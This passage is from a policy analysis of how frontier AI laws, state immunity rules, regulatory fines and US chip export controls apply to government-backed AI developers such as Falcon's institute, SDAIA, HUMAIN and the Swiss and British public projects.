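All three acts exclude risks arising from the federal government's "lawful activity" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, but they have no such exclusion for foreign governments. A private developer that supplied a foreign army with a frontier model would therefore have to consider the dangers of that army's use, even if the army broke none of its own country's laws.

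### Bills in Congress

The three main US proposals for a national frontier AI law in 2026 were the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None had passed by early December. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's duties increase with the size of the developer, and quotes Franklin saying that it focuses on "the handful of companies" doing the most advanced work.

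The sponsors' descriptions leave unclear whether a bill would cover a state developer. If Congress copied the New York definition, the bill would exclude other countries' ministries and government institutes as well as American ones. If the bill used "person" without defining it, courts would probably start by assuming that the word excludes governments. In *Wells*, the California court discussed one such decision, in which the US Supreme Court held that American states were not "persons" whom private citizens could sue for fraud under the federal False Claims Act.

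A size test in the FRONTIER Act would raise the same difficulty as the states' revenue test unless it counted public budgets. Congress could avoid this with one sentence defining "developer" to include any government body or foreign state enterprise it did not choose to exempt. An exemption for American defence work would be easier to defend than an accidental omission of foreign state developers, since national security is one of the main reasons for regulating frontier AI.

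### South Korea lists state agencies

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates "AI business operators", which can be companies, organisations, individuals or state agencies that develop AI or use it to offer products or services. A public research institute that released a model for others to build on would probably qualify.

The definition also requires the operator to do business connected with the AI industry. A ministry that bought a chatbot for its own staff would normally be only a user. The status of a ministry that trains a model for internal use is less clear, because it develops the model but doesn't supply it to anyone.

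A separate article sets safety duties for systems trained with large amounts of compute, and the act's implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Under the decree, whether these duties apply also depends on how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. Operators of such systems must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The act exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or security, within limits set by the decree. As in the EU, a model with both civilian and military uses would not qualify.

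The act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so a foreign state institute could come under it by offering a model in Korea. Foreign operators must appoint a local representative if they are large enough by total revenue, revenue from AI services, or Korean users, with the user threshold set at an average of at least a million a day. User numbers are a better measure for state developers than revenue alone, because a government institute could reach a million people with a free service.

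### China regulates services to the public

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, have no compute threshold. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. A "provider" can be any organisation or individual, including one that offers a service through an API. The rules do not cover companies, universities, research institutions and public cultural bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

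Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute with strong government backing, develops a family of language models called InternLM. While its researchers only train and test a model, the Interim Measures do not apply, however much compute they use. Once the laboratory opens a chatbot to the public, it becomes a provider like any company. The laboratory and a state-backed institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences did not get a general exemption. Each had a model in the first group that regulators cleared for public use, in August 2023, alongside products from Baidu and other firms.

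Releasing open weights is hard to classify as either research or service. A laboratory that publishes a model for download makes the technology available but does not itself generate anything for the public. A company that builds an app on the weights is more clearly the provider, and would have to complete the security assessment and register its algorithm where the rules require it. A large model could therefore spread widely before anyone had duties under the Interim Measures.

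China's rules are largely meant to control what the public sees, so they do much less about a laboratory that trains a dangerous model and keeps it private. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, since it leaves unreleased models mostly unregulated. New York would regulate a private company in that position but not a state one.

### Home countries have few rules for their own models

None of the six developers' home countries has a binding law with a compute threshold for foundation models. Their general laws still apply, and data protection law is the most relevant because developers often train on text that contains personal information. The treatment of public bodies varies by country.

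The United Arab Emirates has relied on strategies and a 2024 charter of AI principles, which do not create enforceable duties for model developers. Its 2021 federal data protection law excludes government data and the government authorities that control or process personal data. The Technology Innovation Institute can probably rely on that exclusion as part of the Abu Dhabi government, but a private developer could not. Falcon may therefore face more binding rules in Europe than at home.

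Saudi Arabia's guidance on AI ethics and generative AI is voluntary. SDAIA, which wrote it, was also ALLaM's first developer. The kingdom's personal data law is broader than the Emirati one because it covers public entities as well as private companies and individuals, so it applied to ALLaM before and after the move from SDAIA to HUMAIN. However, the law does not limit how capable a model may be or set tests it should pass.

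Switzerland's federal data protection act covers both private parties and federal bodies, but federal bodies generally need a basis in law before they process personal data. ETH Zurich and EPFL therefore face stricter rules by default than a Swiss start-up would, although the act relaxes some requirements for research. In February 2025, the government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights rather than copy the EU AI Act. It planned to consult by the end of 2026 on a bill to implement the convention.

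That convention reverses the American approach. Countries that join must apply its principles to public authorities and to private actors working for them. It would cover, for example, a Swiss public body that used Apertus to make decisions about people. Countries have more freedom in how they address risks from the rest of the private sector. The convention excludes national defence, lets countries exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems that are not yet in use. It has no compute threshold, so it would not require a developer to act just because a model was large.

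Britain signed the same convention in September 2024 but has no frontier AI statute. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to impose legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. UK data protection law applies to both public authorities and private companies, so it covers UK-LLM and Cosine. Neither would have to give the British government a safety framework or an incident report for a 10^26 FLOP model unless the conditions of its computing grant required one.

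### The same model under each law

The table compares these laws using a hypothetical government research institute that trains a language model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. The institute has a $1 billion budget and no sales, publishes the weights, and offers a free chat service worldwide. The table also shows what changes if a state-owned company does the same, or if the institute keeps the model for civilian use inside its own government. The developer is foreign in the first six rows and belongs to the country in question in the last four.

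| Law | Institute releases the model | State-owned company releases it | Institute keeps it internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it acts commercially; systemic-risk duties apply | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | Uncertain; probably only the basic duties if it does count | Yes; probably as a large developer, through its affiliates | Uncertain |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Probably | No |
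| Illinois SB 315 | No | Probably | No |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Yes, if the system meets the other tests as well as the compute threshold | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not, without an effect in Korea |
| China's Interim Measures | Yes, for the chat service if it is open to the mainland public | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| UAE | No frontier rules; probably outside the federal data law | Federal data law only | As for release |
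| Saudi Arabia | Data law only | Data law only | Data law only |
| Switzerland | Data law, in its stricter form for federal bodies | Data law | As for release |
| United Kingdom | Data law only | Data law only | Data law only |

The chat service matters most in China, while the developer's legal form matters most in New York and Illinois. A government that turned its institute into a company would bring the model under those two states' laws, probably in the stricter tier. That would give a government wanting to avoid those duties a reason to keep its most powerful model inside a ministry, where outsiders already have the least insight into what is happening.

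## Enforcing rules against a state: immunity, fines and self-supervision

Even when a law covers a state developer, the enforcing authority needs the power to proceed against that developer and a way to collect a penalty. A foreign state's ministry may have duties under the EU AI Act and still be immune in a French court. If it loses its claim to immunity and then the case, it may still pay nothing because it has no property that can legally be seized. In the developer's own country, the difficulty is that the government supervises itself; immunity is rarely the obstacle.

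### Sovereign acts and commercial acts

Under international law, state immunity limits when one state's courts or authorities may proceed against another state. Courts once gave foreign governments almost complete protection, but as governments began running businesses such as railways and merchant ships, most countries adopted a narrower rule. A state is now generally immune for sovereign acts, such as commanding an army, but not for commercial ones, such as buying boots for its soldiers.

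The main attempt to write down the rules of state immunity is the United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property, which the General Assembly adopted in 2004. It needs 30 parties to take effect, and the Dutch government's treaty database lists 25 (Overheid.nl, *United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property*). Saudi Arabia and Switzerland have joined, Britain has signed but not joined, and the United Arab Emirates and the United States have done neither. Courts still consult the text as evidence of customary law. American courts apply their own statute, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA) (US Code, 2010).

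| | UN Convention | FSIA |
|---|---|---|
| In force? | No | Since 1977 |
| What makes an act commercial? | Mainly its nature, though some countries' courts may also consider its purpose | Only its nature |
| Do separate state bodies count as the state? | Only while they exercise sovereign authority | Yes, if they are organs of the state or it owns most of their shares |
| What can a winner seize from the state itself? | Property in commercial use in that country, if connected with the body that lost | Property in commercial use in the US, normally only if used for the activity in dispute |
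| What can a winner seize from a separate state company? | The same, if the company counts as the state at all | Any of its US property, if it does business there and lost over a commercial activity |
| Can a court fine a state for ignoring its orders? | No | Appeals courts disagree |

Immunity from seizure is much harder to overcome than immunity from judgment. The convention protects embassy bank accounts, military property and central bank reserves even after a state has lost in court, and American law is similar. A state company's debts are also its own, so if a court ordered HUMAIN to pay, the winner could not normally collect from a Saudi ministry unless the company had hidden or shed assets to avoid the claim. A government that moves a model from an authority to a company therefore gives up some immunity but limits its losses to what the company owns.

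These rules fit regulation badly because their drafters had business disputes in mind. The convention's commercial exception covers disputes over transactions between a state and a foreign person or company, and a regulator that wants to see a safety framework is not a party to any transaction. The convention also deals only with courts, which it defines as bodies with judicial functions, so it does not obviously apply to decisions of the European Commission. If it does not, a state developer could not use the convention to resist such a decision, and the Commission could not use the commercial exception to defend it. Both would have to argue from customary international law, which is vaguer.

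The FSIA is easier for a regulator to use. A claim only has to be "based upon" a commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States, and a direct effect there can be enough. So if California's attorney general sued a foreign state developer for breaking SB 53, a court could hear the case as long as the breach concerned a commercial release.

### The Halkbank case

The best-known recent test of these rules was the US prosecution of Halkbank, a bank mostly owned by Turkey. In 2019, prosecutors charged it with helping Iran evade sanctions by secretly moving $20 billion in restricted funds and faking food shipments to justify the transfers (Cohen, 2026, *Judge to weigh US deal to end Halkbank prosecution*). The bank claimed immunity as an arm of the Turkish state.

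In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that the FSIA gives no immunity in criminal cases and sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether older, judge-made law did. In *United States v. Zarrab (Turkiye Halk Bankasi)* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found no tradition of shielding state-owned companies from prosecution over their commercial activities. It also deferred to the executive branch, reasoning that the government had already decided against immunity by bringing charges.

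The court relied partly on old cases in which judges had asked what a state body did. In 1924, the National Railways of Mexico were immune because the Mexican government ran them much as it ran the post office. In 1929, a mining company mostly owned by the French government was not immune, because it was legally separate from its shareholders. A later case suggested that a bank partly owned by Ecuador might be immune when it issued the country's coins. A state company can therefore be immune for some activities but not others.

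Everyone involved accepted that Turkey itself was different, and the prosecutors said they would not indict a state. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs website, the ruling cleared the way for cases against other state-owned entities. A state-owned AI company would be such an entity, but a ministry would not.

The prosecution nevertheless ended without a trial. In March 2026 the Trump administration and Halkbank announced a settlement in which the bank agreed to avoid transactions that benefit Iran and to let an outside monitor review its compliance. The bank paid nothing and admitted no crime. The monitor, Ernst & Young, found no breaches over the next 90 days. Hürriyet Daily News' *US court dismisses case against Türkiye's Halkbank* cites a statement by the bank that the court approved the dismissal on 17 June.

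The 2024 ruling on immunity still stands, but it did not decide how the case ended. Turkey's president had raised the matter with Donald Trump, and relations between the two countries had improved. A private bank facing the same charges would not have had a president to raise its case. Any prosecution of a foreign state's AI company would be open to the same kind of bargaining, especially if that state were an important customer or ally.

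Halkbank is also only a partial precedent for AI law, because the penalties in the California, New York and Illinois acts are civil. The FSIA applies to civil cases, and under it judges decide on immunity instead of deferring to the executive. A state attorney general could therefore sue without the executive first deciding against immunity. But the FSIA also protects a foreign state, though not its separate agencies and companies, from punitive damages. A ministry could argue that a $1 million civil penalty is punitive, a defence that a company such as HUMAIN could not use.

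### Falcon's free weights, SDAIA's public service and HUMAIN's sales

A US court would probably treat the release of Falcon's weights as commercial. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research institute, could argue that the release is a sovereign act because it gives the weights away to advance science and raise the country's standing, as a public university publishes its findings. But under a definition in the US Code's *Findings and declaration of purpose* (2023), courts must ignore an activity's purpose, and the Supreme Court has asked whether a private party would engage in the same kind of action in the course of trade. Private companies such as Meta do publish weights, for business reasons. The institute's parent council also offered to invest in businesses built on Falcon, and the first licence required royalties.

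In the EU, a foreign government institute is unlikely to be both covered by the AI Act and immune, because the Act applies only to providers that supply a model commercially. If the Commission proves commercial supply, it will also have made most of the case against immunity, although EU product law and immunity law do not define "commercial" in exactly the same way. California's SB 53 does not require commercial supply and applies from the start of training. If it covers foreign government institutes at all, it could cover one that secretly trained a frontier model for its own government, and that institute would very likely be immune.

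Copyright may be a greater risk for the institute. Under the UN Convention, a state cannot claim immunity from claims that it infringed copyright in the country where the court sits. A French publisher could sue in France over a model trained on its books, but it would have to show that the infringement happened in France, not only where the model was trained.

SDAIA, as a Saudi public authority, has a stronger claim to immunity. It could say that its Arabic chat service was a public service, much like the Mexican railways. A court that considers purpose might agree, but one that looks only at the nature of the activity would notice that OpenAI sells a similar service and that SDAIA also let IBM and Microsoft offer ALLaM to their cloud customers. The sensible result is to divide SDAIA's work by activity, so that it is immune when it uses ALLaM to process government files but not when it distributes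 the model through IBM. Winning would still be of limited use to a claimant, because SDAIA's core work is governmental and an American court would probably treat its property as that of the Saudi state.

HUMAIN, a company that sells access to models, has the weakest claim to immunity. It could point to its national mission and its royal chairman, and it might be immune for a task it performed on the state's orders, as the Ecuadorean bank was for issuing coins, but selling access to a chatbot is not such a task. American law may not count HUMAIN as part of the state. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that a company qualifies through ownership only if the foreign state holds most of its shares directly. The kingdom owns HUMAIN through the Public Investment Fund, so if a court regarded the fund as a separate body, HUMAIN would have to show that it was itself an organ of the state.

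The fund has already lost a similar argument. In 2023 a federal court in California ordered it to hand over documents in a lawsuit between the PGA Tour and LIV Golf, a rival tour that the fund finances. The fund claimed immunity, but the court held that its involvement in LIV was commercial. The parties dropped the lawsuit before an appeals court could rule.

### How the European fine works for a body without turnover

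The AI Act's maximum fine for a model provider is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage matters only for providers with a turnover above €500 million, so the maximum for an institute with no sales is €15 million. The Commission must prove intent or negligence and keep the fine proportionate.

€15 million is a large sum for most of the state projects described so far. At an assumed price of €2.50 per GPU-hour, it would pay for the 6 million GPU-hours of the main Apertus run. It would be only about a fifteenth of the computing bill for a government that could afford 10^26 FLOP at the same price and efficiency.

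As with the American revenue tests, public funding is hard to classify. If the federal grant counted as turnover, ETH Zurich's income of about 2 billion Swiss francs would raise the maximum fine to around 60 million francs. For HUMAIN, it is unclear whether its sister companies' turnover counts. The Act refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention its corporate group, whereas EU competition law often counts the whole group. If the Commission counted stc, the telecoms company that the same fund controls, the maximum would be hundreds of millions of euros.

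The Act treats public bodies differently in some of its other penalties. National authorities impose the fines for breaches of the rules on AI systems, and each member state decides how far those fines apply to its own public bodies. Under the article reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, the percentage of turnover applies only if the offender is an "undertaking", the EU term for a body engaged in economic activity. EU institutions have their own, lower maximums. None of these distinctions appears in the article on model providers, which the European Commission's *Article 101* gives as amended in July 2026. A public university and a private company with the same turnover therefore face the same maximum fine.

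The Commission may not be able to collect fines from all state-backed developers in the same way. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* requires national authorities to enforce the Commission's fines against "persons other than States". HUMAIN is plainly such a person, so the Commission could have any bank accounts HUMAIN holds in Frankfurt seized under ordinary German procedure. This requirement does not cover a ministry, which is plainly part of the state. A research institute or university with its own legal personality probably counts as separate from the state, but the Technology Innovation Institute could argue that it is part of the Abu Dhabi government.

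The EU can also impose financial penalties on its own member states. If a state disobeys a judgment of the Court of Justice, the Commission can return to the court and propose a lump sum or a recurring penalty that reflects the state's ability to pay, according to the European Commission's *Financial sanctions*. If a French ministry refused to document its model, France could eventually have to pay, but only after two rounds of litigation. This system does not cover Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Switzerland or Britain.

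Against a foreign state developer, the Commission's power to restrict a model may therefore be more useful than its power to fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings. It can also demand access to the model's weights, source code and host machines, and require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider can't watch the evaluation.

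An order to stop supplying a model would hurt HUMAIN, which would lose customers if it could not sell in Europe. It would hurt the Technology Innovation Institute much less, because the institute earns little or nothing from downloads, and people who already have the Falcon weights would keep them. The demand for access is hard to enforce if the machines are in Abu Dhabi, because the Commission's experts cannot enter the building without the Emirates' consent.

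### What regulators have done to public bodies

The Commission's power to fine model providers is only a few months old, so data protection offers better evidence of how regulators treat the state. EU data protection law lets each country choose whether regulators can fine its public authorities. Germany largely exempts them. The Dutch regulator fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for its unlawful use of nationality data in childcare benefit cases, and another €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

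The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, reduces fines for public bodies to spare public money. In 2024 it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing details of its entire workforce, and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without this policy. The policy is reasonable, since the fine comes out of policing and goes back to the Treasury. But it also means that fines designed for companies do little to deter ministries.

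Comparable fines against a foreign ministry are hard to find, but regulators have fined state-owned companies. In 2017 the European Commission fined Singapore Airlines €74.8 million for its part in an air cargo cartel, even though Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, owns most of the airline. The airline's position closely resembles HUMAIN's. Singapore Airlines also flies to Europe, so it had a strong reason to pay the fine.

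A case about Clearview AI, an American company that sells face recognition to police forces, tested whether a private supplier can avoid regulation because its customers are governments. The British regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine because Clearview's clients were foreign law enforcement bodies, whose activities it thought British law should not control. In October 2025 a higher tribunal rejected that reasoning and held that the company's work fell within the regulator's reach. The same defence would presumably fail for MiniMax, which trained a model for HUMAIN. But Clearview has no European office and has reportedly left several European fines unpaid, so being based abroad can protect a private company about as well as immunity protects a state.

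### When the regulator's own government builds the model

Until 2025 SDAIA combined roles that most countries keep apart. It wrote Saudi Arabia's guidance on AI ethics, enforced the kingdom's personal data law and developed ALLaM. If someone had complained in 2024 that ALLaM's training data contained her private details, the complaint would have gone to the authority that built the model.

HUMAIN's takeover of the project separated the developer from the regulator. This is an improvement, because SDAIA's staff no longer have to judge their own work. But the Crown Prince chairs SDAIA's board, HUMAIN and the fund that owns HUMAIN, so an SDAIA official who wanted to penalise HUMAIN would be acting against a company that their own chairman also chairs.

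In Britain the conflict is milder. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is responsible for the programme that gives start-ups time on Isambard-AI, and also houses the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The government promised the institute priority access to the national AI computers, which officials in the same department allocate. If Cosine's Lumen Sovereign performed badly in a safety test, the result would embarrass the department that had supported the model.

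But the British government does not train these models itself, and the institute is not a regulator. It relies on developers' cooperation and has no statutory power to demand a model or block its release. The Information Commissioner has statutory powers over personal data, is independent of ministers and has fined ministries. Switzerland's data protection commissioner, whom parliament elects, has similar but weaker powers. The commissioner can issue binding orders to federal bodies such as ETH Zurich but cannot fine them, because the fines in the Swiss act apply only to private persons.

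The objection to self-supervision is that a government that wants its model to succeed will be slow to look for faults in it. American nuclear policy is the classic example. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics believed it put promotion ahead of safety. The government's own weapons plants stayed under internal supervision for longer, and some badly contaminated their surroundings. In 1988 Congress created an outside safety board for those plants, with power to make recommendations but not give orders.

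Defenders of state development reply that ministers control a public body far more directly than a regulator controls a company. A minister can stop a training run with a phone call, replace the director or withhold next year's budget without proving that anyone broke a rule, whereas a regulator has to find evidence, follow a procedure and often win in court. HUMAIN's chief executive would speed up data centres at the Crown Prince's request, and would presumably slow them down just as readily if asked.

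But in the nuclear case, the American government had complete control over its weapons plants and still allowed the contamination, because it wanted the weapons. Direct control helps only if the minister hears about a danger and cares more about it than about the project. Although it is a good way to stop a model, it is a poor way to find out whether the model should be stopped. An outside evaluator can find that out without any power to fine, provided it can inspect the model and publish what it learns.

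In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive cannot prosecute government departments for breaking workplace safety law, so it issues a "Crown censure", a formal record that it had enough evidence to have expected a conviction. The Ministry of Defence has received several after deaths in training. A censure carries no fine, but it is public and ministers have to answer for it in Parliament. It would work less well for Saudi Arabia's ALLaM or the Emirates' Falcon, because neither country has an elected parliament that can remove the government.

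The argument from ministerial control does not fit Apertus well either, because professors run the project. If a future version turned out to be dangerous, no minister could simply order its withdrawal. An independent regulator would therefore add more in Switzerland than one might expect given that the universities are publicly owned.

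## Reaching state developers through chips, clouds and public machines

A government that wants to train a large model needs thousands of advanced chips, or access to a computer that has them. Few governments can make such chips, so most depend on a supplier, who can attach conditions. State immunity is little help to the buyer, because it may protect a ministry from a lawsuit but does not oblige another country to sell it chips.

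The supplier of computing power can be a country that controls chip exports, a cloud company that rents out computers, or a public body that runs a national supercomputer. All three can act before training starts, when a regulator of finished models has nothing to inspect.

### American chip controls and the diffusion rule

NVIDIA, an American company, designs most of the chips that state developers use, and US export law still applies to those chips abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls. When a sale needs a licence, the exporter tells the bureau who will receive the chips and what they are for. The bureau can refuse the licence, limit the quantity or attach conditions. If the buyer breaks the conditions, the bureau can block the next shipment, which is a serious threat to an AI developer because its chips become outdated within a few years.

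In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to extend this system worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, buyers that accepted safety and security measures would get access to large clusters of chips. Eighteen allies, including Britain, could buy almost freely. For most other countries, including Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the rule limited imports through 2027 to the equivalent of about 50,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, with extra room for approved data-centre operators.

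Of all American export rules, the control on weights came closest to attaching a compute threshold to the chips. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including models that foreigners trained on US-controlled chips. A Gulf government that trained such a model would have needed American permission to send the weights to many other countries. But the rule restricted only where the weights could go, without requiring anyone to test a model or limit its size. It also exempted open-weight models such as Falcon and Apertus.

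To become an approved operator, a company must show that it can protect its buildings, networks and staff, obey US export law and respect human rights, according to the regulation as it appeared in August 2026 on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade rules. The company, its parent bodies and their personnel must also have no ties to military end users. Read literally, that condition would be hard for a state developer to meet. For example, the head of the council that owns the Technology Innovation Institute also chaired the Emirati state's defence group.

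The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it. An older licence requirement stayed in force for chips going to certain groups of countries, one of which included Saudi Arabia and the Emirates.

### The licences for HUMAIN and G42

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip exports to HUMAIN and to G42 of Abu Dhabi. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Even if each chip ran no faster than the older ones that trained Apertus, 35,000 of them together could perform 10^25 operations in about 11 days and 10^26 in three and a half months. The licences therefore allow training runs far larger than any known run by a state developer.

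The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The Commerce Department said it would monitor compliance, but its public statements did not set out the requirements. "Security" probably means keeping chips and computing time away from China, the main worry in American chip policy. "Reporting" could mean anything from counting the chips to naming every large customer. The approvals may also include a private term about training runs, but the department has not announced one.

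In July 2026 the bureau treated the Emirates far more generously. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive advanced chips without a licence. State-owned corporations and government agencies' contractors and grantees still need a licence unless the bureau approves them by name. It approved G42 and its cloud business, Core42, but that approval expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again, which gives G42 a strong reason to continue its talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

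| Recipient | Position in December 2026 | Published conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati ministries and armed forces | No licence needed since July 2026 | General limits on end use |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No licence needed if it counts as a government agency; otherwise it must seek approval or a licence | Depends on its status |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | Must become American or reapply; security and reporting terms on the 2025 approval |
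| Eight American companies in the Emirates, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI | No licence needed | General limits on end use |
| HUMAIN | Licence needed; up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents approved in 2025 | Security and reporting, without published detail |

It is unclear whether the Technology Innovation Institute is a government agency or a "grantee". It is part of a council of the Abu Dhabi government, so it has a good claim to be an agency. But Abu Dhabi is one emirate in a federation, and a research institute funded by a council might be a grantee instead. The institute could settle the question by asking the bureau for approval, which the Commerce Secretary must decide on within 30 days.

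The rule makes it easier for an Emirati ministry to buy chips than for a state-owned company, yet ministries are the developers that are hardest to regulate in other ways. New York and Illinois, for example, exclude them from their frontier AI laws. If the Emirates wanted to train a secret model, they would have two reasons under American law to do it inside the government.

In October 2026 HUMAIN announced an expansion with NVIDIA of up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 GPUs, with deliveries from late 2026 into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). But 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the chips are spread evenly across the megawatts, that leaves about 11,000 for everyone else. At the Apertus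 rate, these would still reach 10^25 FLOP in about five weeks. The number of chips in a country therefore overstates what its own developer can use, though in this case the remainder is enough to train a model in the EU's systemic-risk category.

### Controls on who trains, rather than what

The Bureau of Industry and Security's latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to stop companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo from training advanced models on rented chips. The bureau already required a licence to sell chips to such companies. Now it also requires one when a data centre anywhere in the world uses US-controlled chips to give them a "significant" amount of computing power. The rule also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

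Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A GH200, the chip in Isambard-AI and Alps, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. At the speed per chip achieved in training Apertus, 760 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in five days and 10^25 in 16 months. The rule measures the size of the machine a customer can use, whereas the AI Act measures the computation used to train a model, which can be large even on a small machine if it runs for long enough.

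The new rule could affect a project like humain-m3, the model that MiniMax trained for HUMAIN. HUMAIN did not say which machines MiniMax used. If HUMAIN gave MiniMax more than the threshold amount of computing power on American chips in Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN would now need a licence, because MiniMax is a Chinese company. This rule would not apply if HUMAIN's own staff did the same training on the same chips, even though the model would be just as capable.

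The published conditions on the Gulf approvals depend mainly on who gets the computing power and where the chips end up. None of them caps the size of a model, requires a safety test or requires a report when a training run passes 10^25 FLOP. General restrictions also forbid some uses, such as work on chemical or nuclear weapons, even for recipients that need no licence. These restrictions would cover a model built to design a nerve agent but not a general-purpose model that could help design one.

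Such a condition would be practical, because the November rule already contains a numerical threshold and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. The bureau evidently thinks data centre operators can tell one kind of work from another. A licence for HUMAIN could use the same approach, for example by requiring notice before any training run above a stated amount of compute.

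### What a cloud company would know about a state customer

A developer that trains on rented machines may never need an export licence. The Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon models on Amazon's cloud (Amazon, 2025). The United States could have required Amazon by law to collect information about the work without claiming any authority over the institute.

Lawmakers could place two kinds of duty on a cloud company. A know-your-customer duty, borrowed from banking, requires the company to check who a customer is and who owns it. A large-run reporting duty requires the company to tell the government when a customer uses enough computing power to train a powerful model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a broader proposal from Heim and colleagues, under which cloud companies would secure models, keep records, check what customers declare and cut off customers that break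 the rules.

Identity checks would have added little in Falcon's case, because the institute openly announced what it was doing. They matter more if a government secretly works through a contractor. But a check of shareholders might miss the connection, since a ministry can control a company by contract without owning any of it.

A report on the size of the training run would have been more informative. When the institute released Falcon 180B, Hugging Face reported that training took about 7 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 NVIDIA A100 chips. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 7 million hours yield no more than 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Amazon could have told a regulator from its billing records alone that the run was large but below 10^25 FLOP. The standard estimate from parameters and tokens is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the maximum, which is normal efficiency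 for a well-run project.

Billing records do not show what the model learned, which data went into it or what the customer will do with it. They can also understate the total training compute, because a developer could pre-train a model on one company's cloud and continue on another's, or on its own machines, and each supplier would see only its part. The EU AI Act makes the developer responsible for adding the parts together.

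In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules that would require American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It does not seem to have made the rules final, so neither duty appears to be in force in the United States for a customer such as the Technology Innovation Institute. Ansari lists President Biden's order on AI, which required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, as revoked. The EU AI Act and the American state laws put their duties on developers, so a cloud company does not take on those duties by renting out machines.

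Narrower duties exist because of China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain chip exports to China only if the recipient screens its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule also requires data centres to check whether customers have owners in China or another embargoed country. A Chinese state laboratory that rented a large cluster in Malaysia would therefore trigger a check and a licence application. Under the November rule, an Emirati or Saudi institute that rented the same cluster would only have to pass the ownership check.

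A cloud company's role changes when it and its customer belong to the same state. HUMAIN rents out computing power and offers models, as does Core42 in Abu Dhabi. If a Saudi ministry trained a model on HUMAIN's machines, a reporting duty in Saudi law would require state-owned HUMAIN to report on the ministry to another state body. American law could impose a reporting duty on HUMAIN only through the terms of its chip licence.

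Cloud companies could also monitor how customers use finished models. Ansari examined 20 ways to govern models in use and found that companies already run the underlying technology for 15 of them. But he rated none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A state that has the weights can move them to its own computers, where no outside company monitors their use.

### Computing time on a public machine

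The operator of a public supercomputer has more leverage than a cloud company, because its users often cannot afford the alternative. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* quotes Alistair Pullen, chief executive of Cosine: "Access to Isambard enables the project, full stop." A company that depends on a public machine to this degree would accept many conditions on its use.

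The British Sovereign AI programme awards start-ups up to 1 million GPU-hours each on Isambard-AI. Applicants must state how many hours they want, which gives the selectors much of what they need to estimate training compute. On safety, public accounts of Cosine's award mostly describe the role of its future customers. Tech.eu reports that the banks, defence firms and other organisations in Cosine's coalition will help define the security requirements and governance standards for its model, Lumen Sovereign. These organisations have good reason to care about leaks of their own data but less reason to care about what others might do with the model. The government's agreement with Cosine may include further terms on testing or release, which would normally appear in a private contract.

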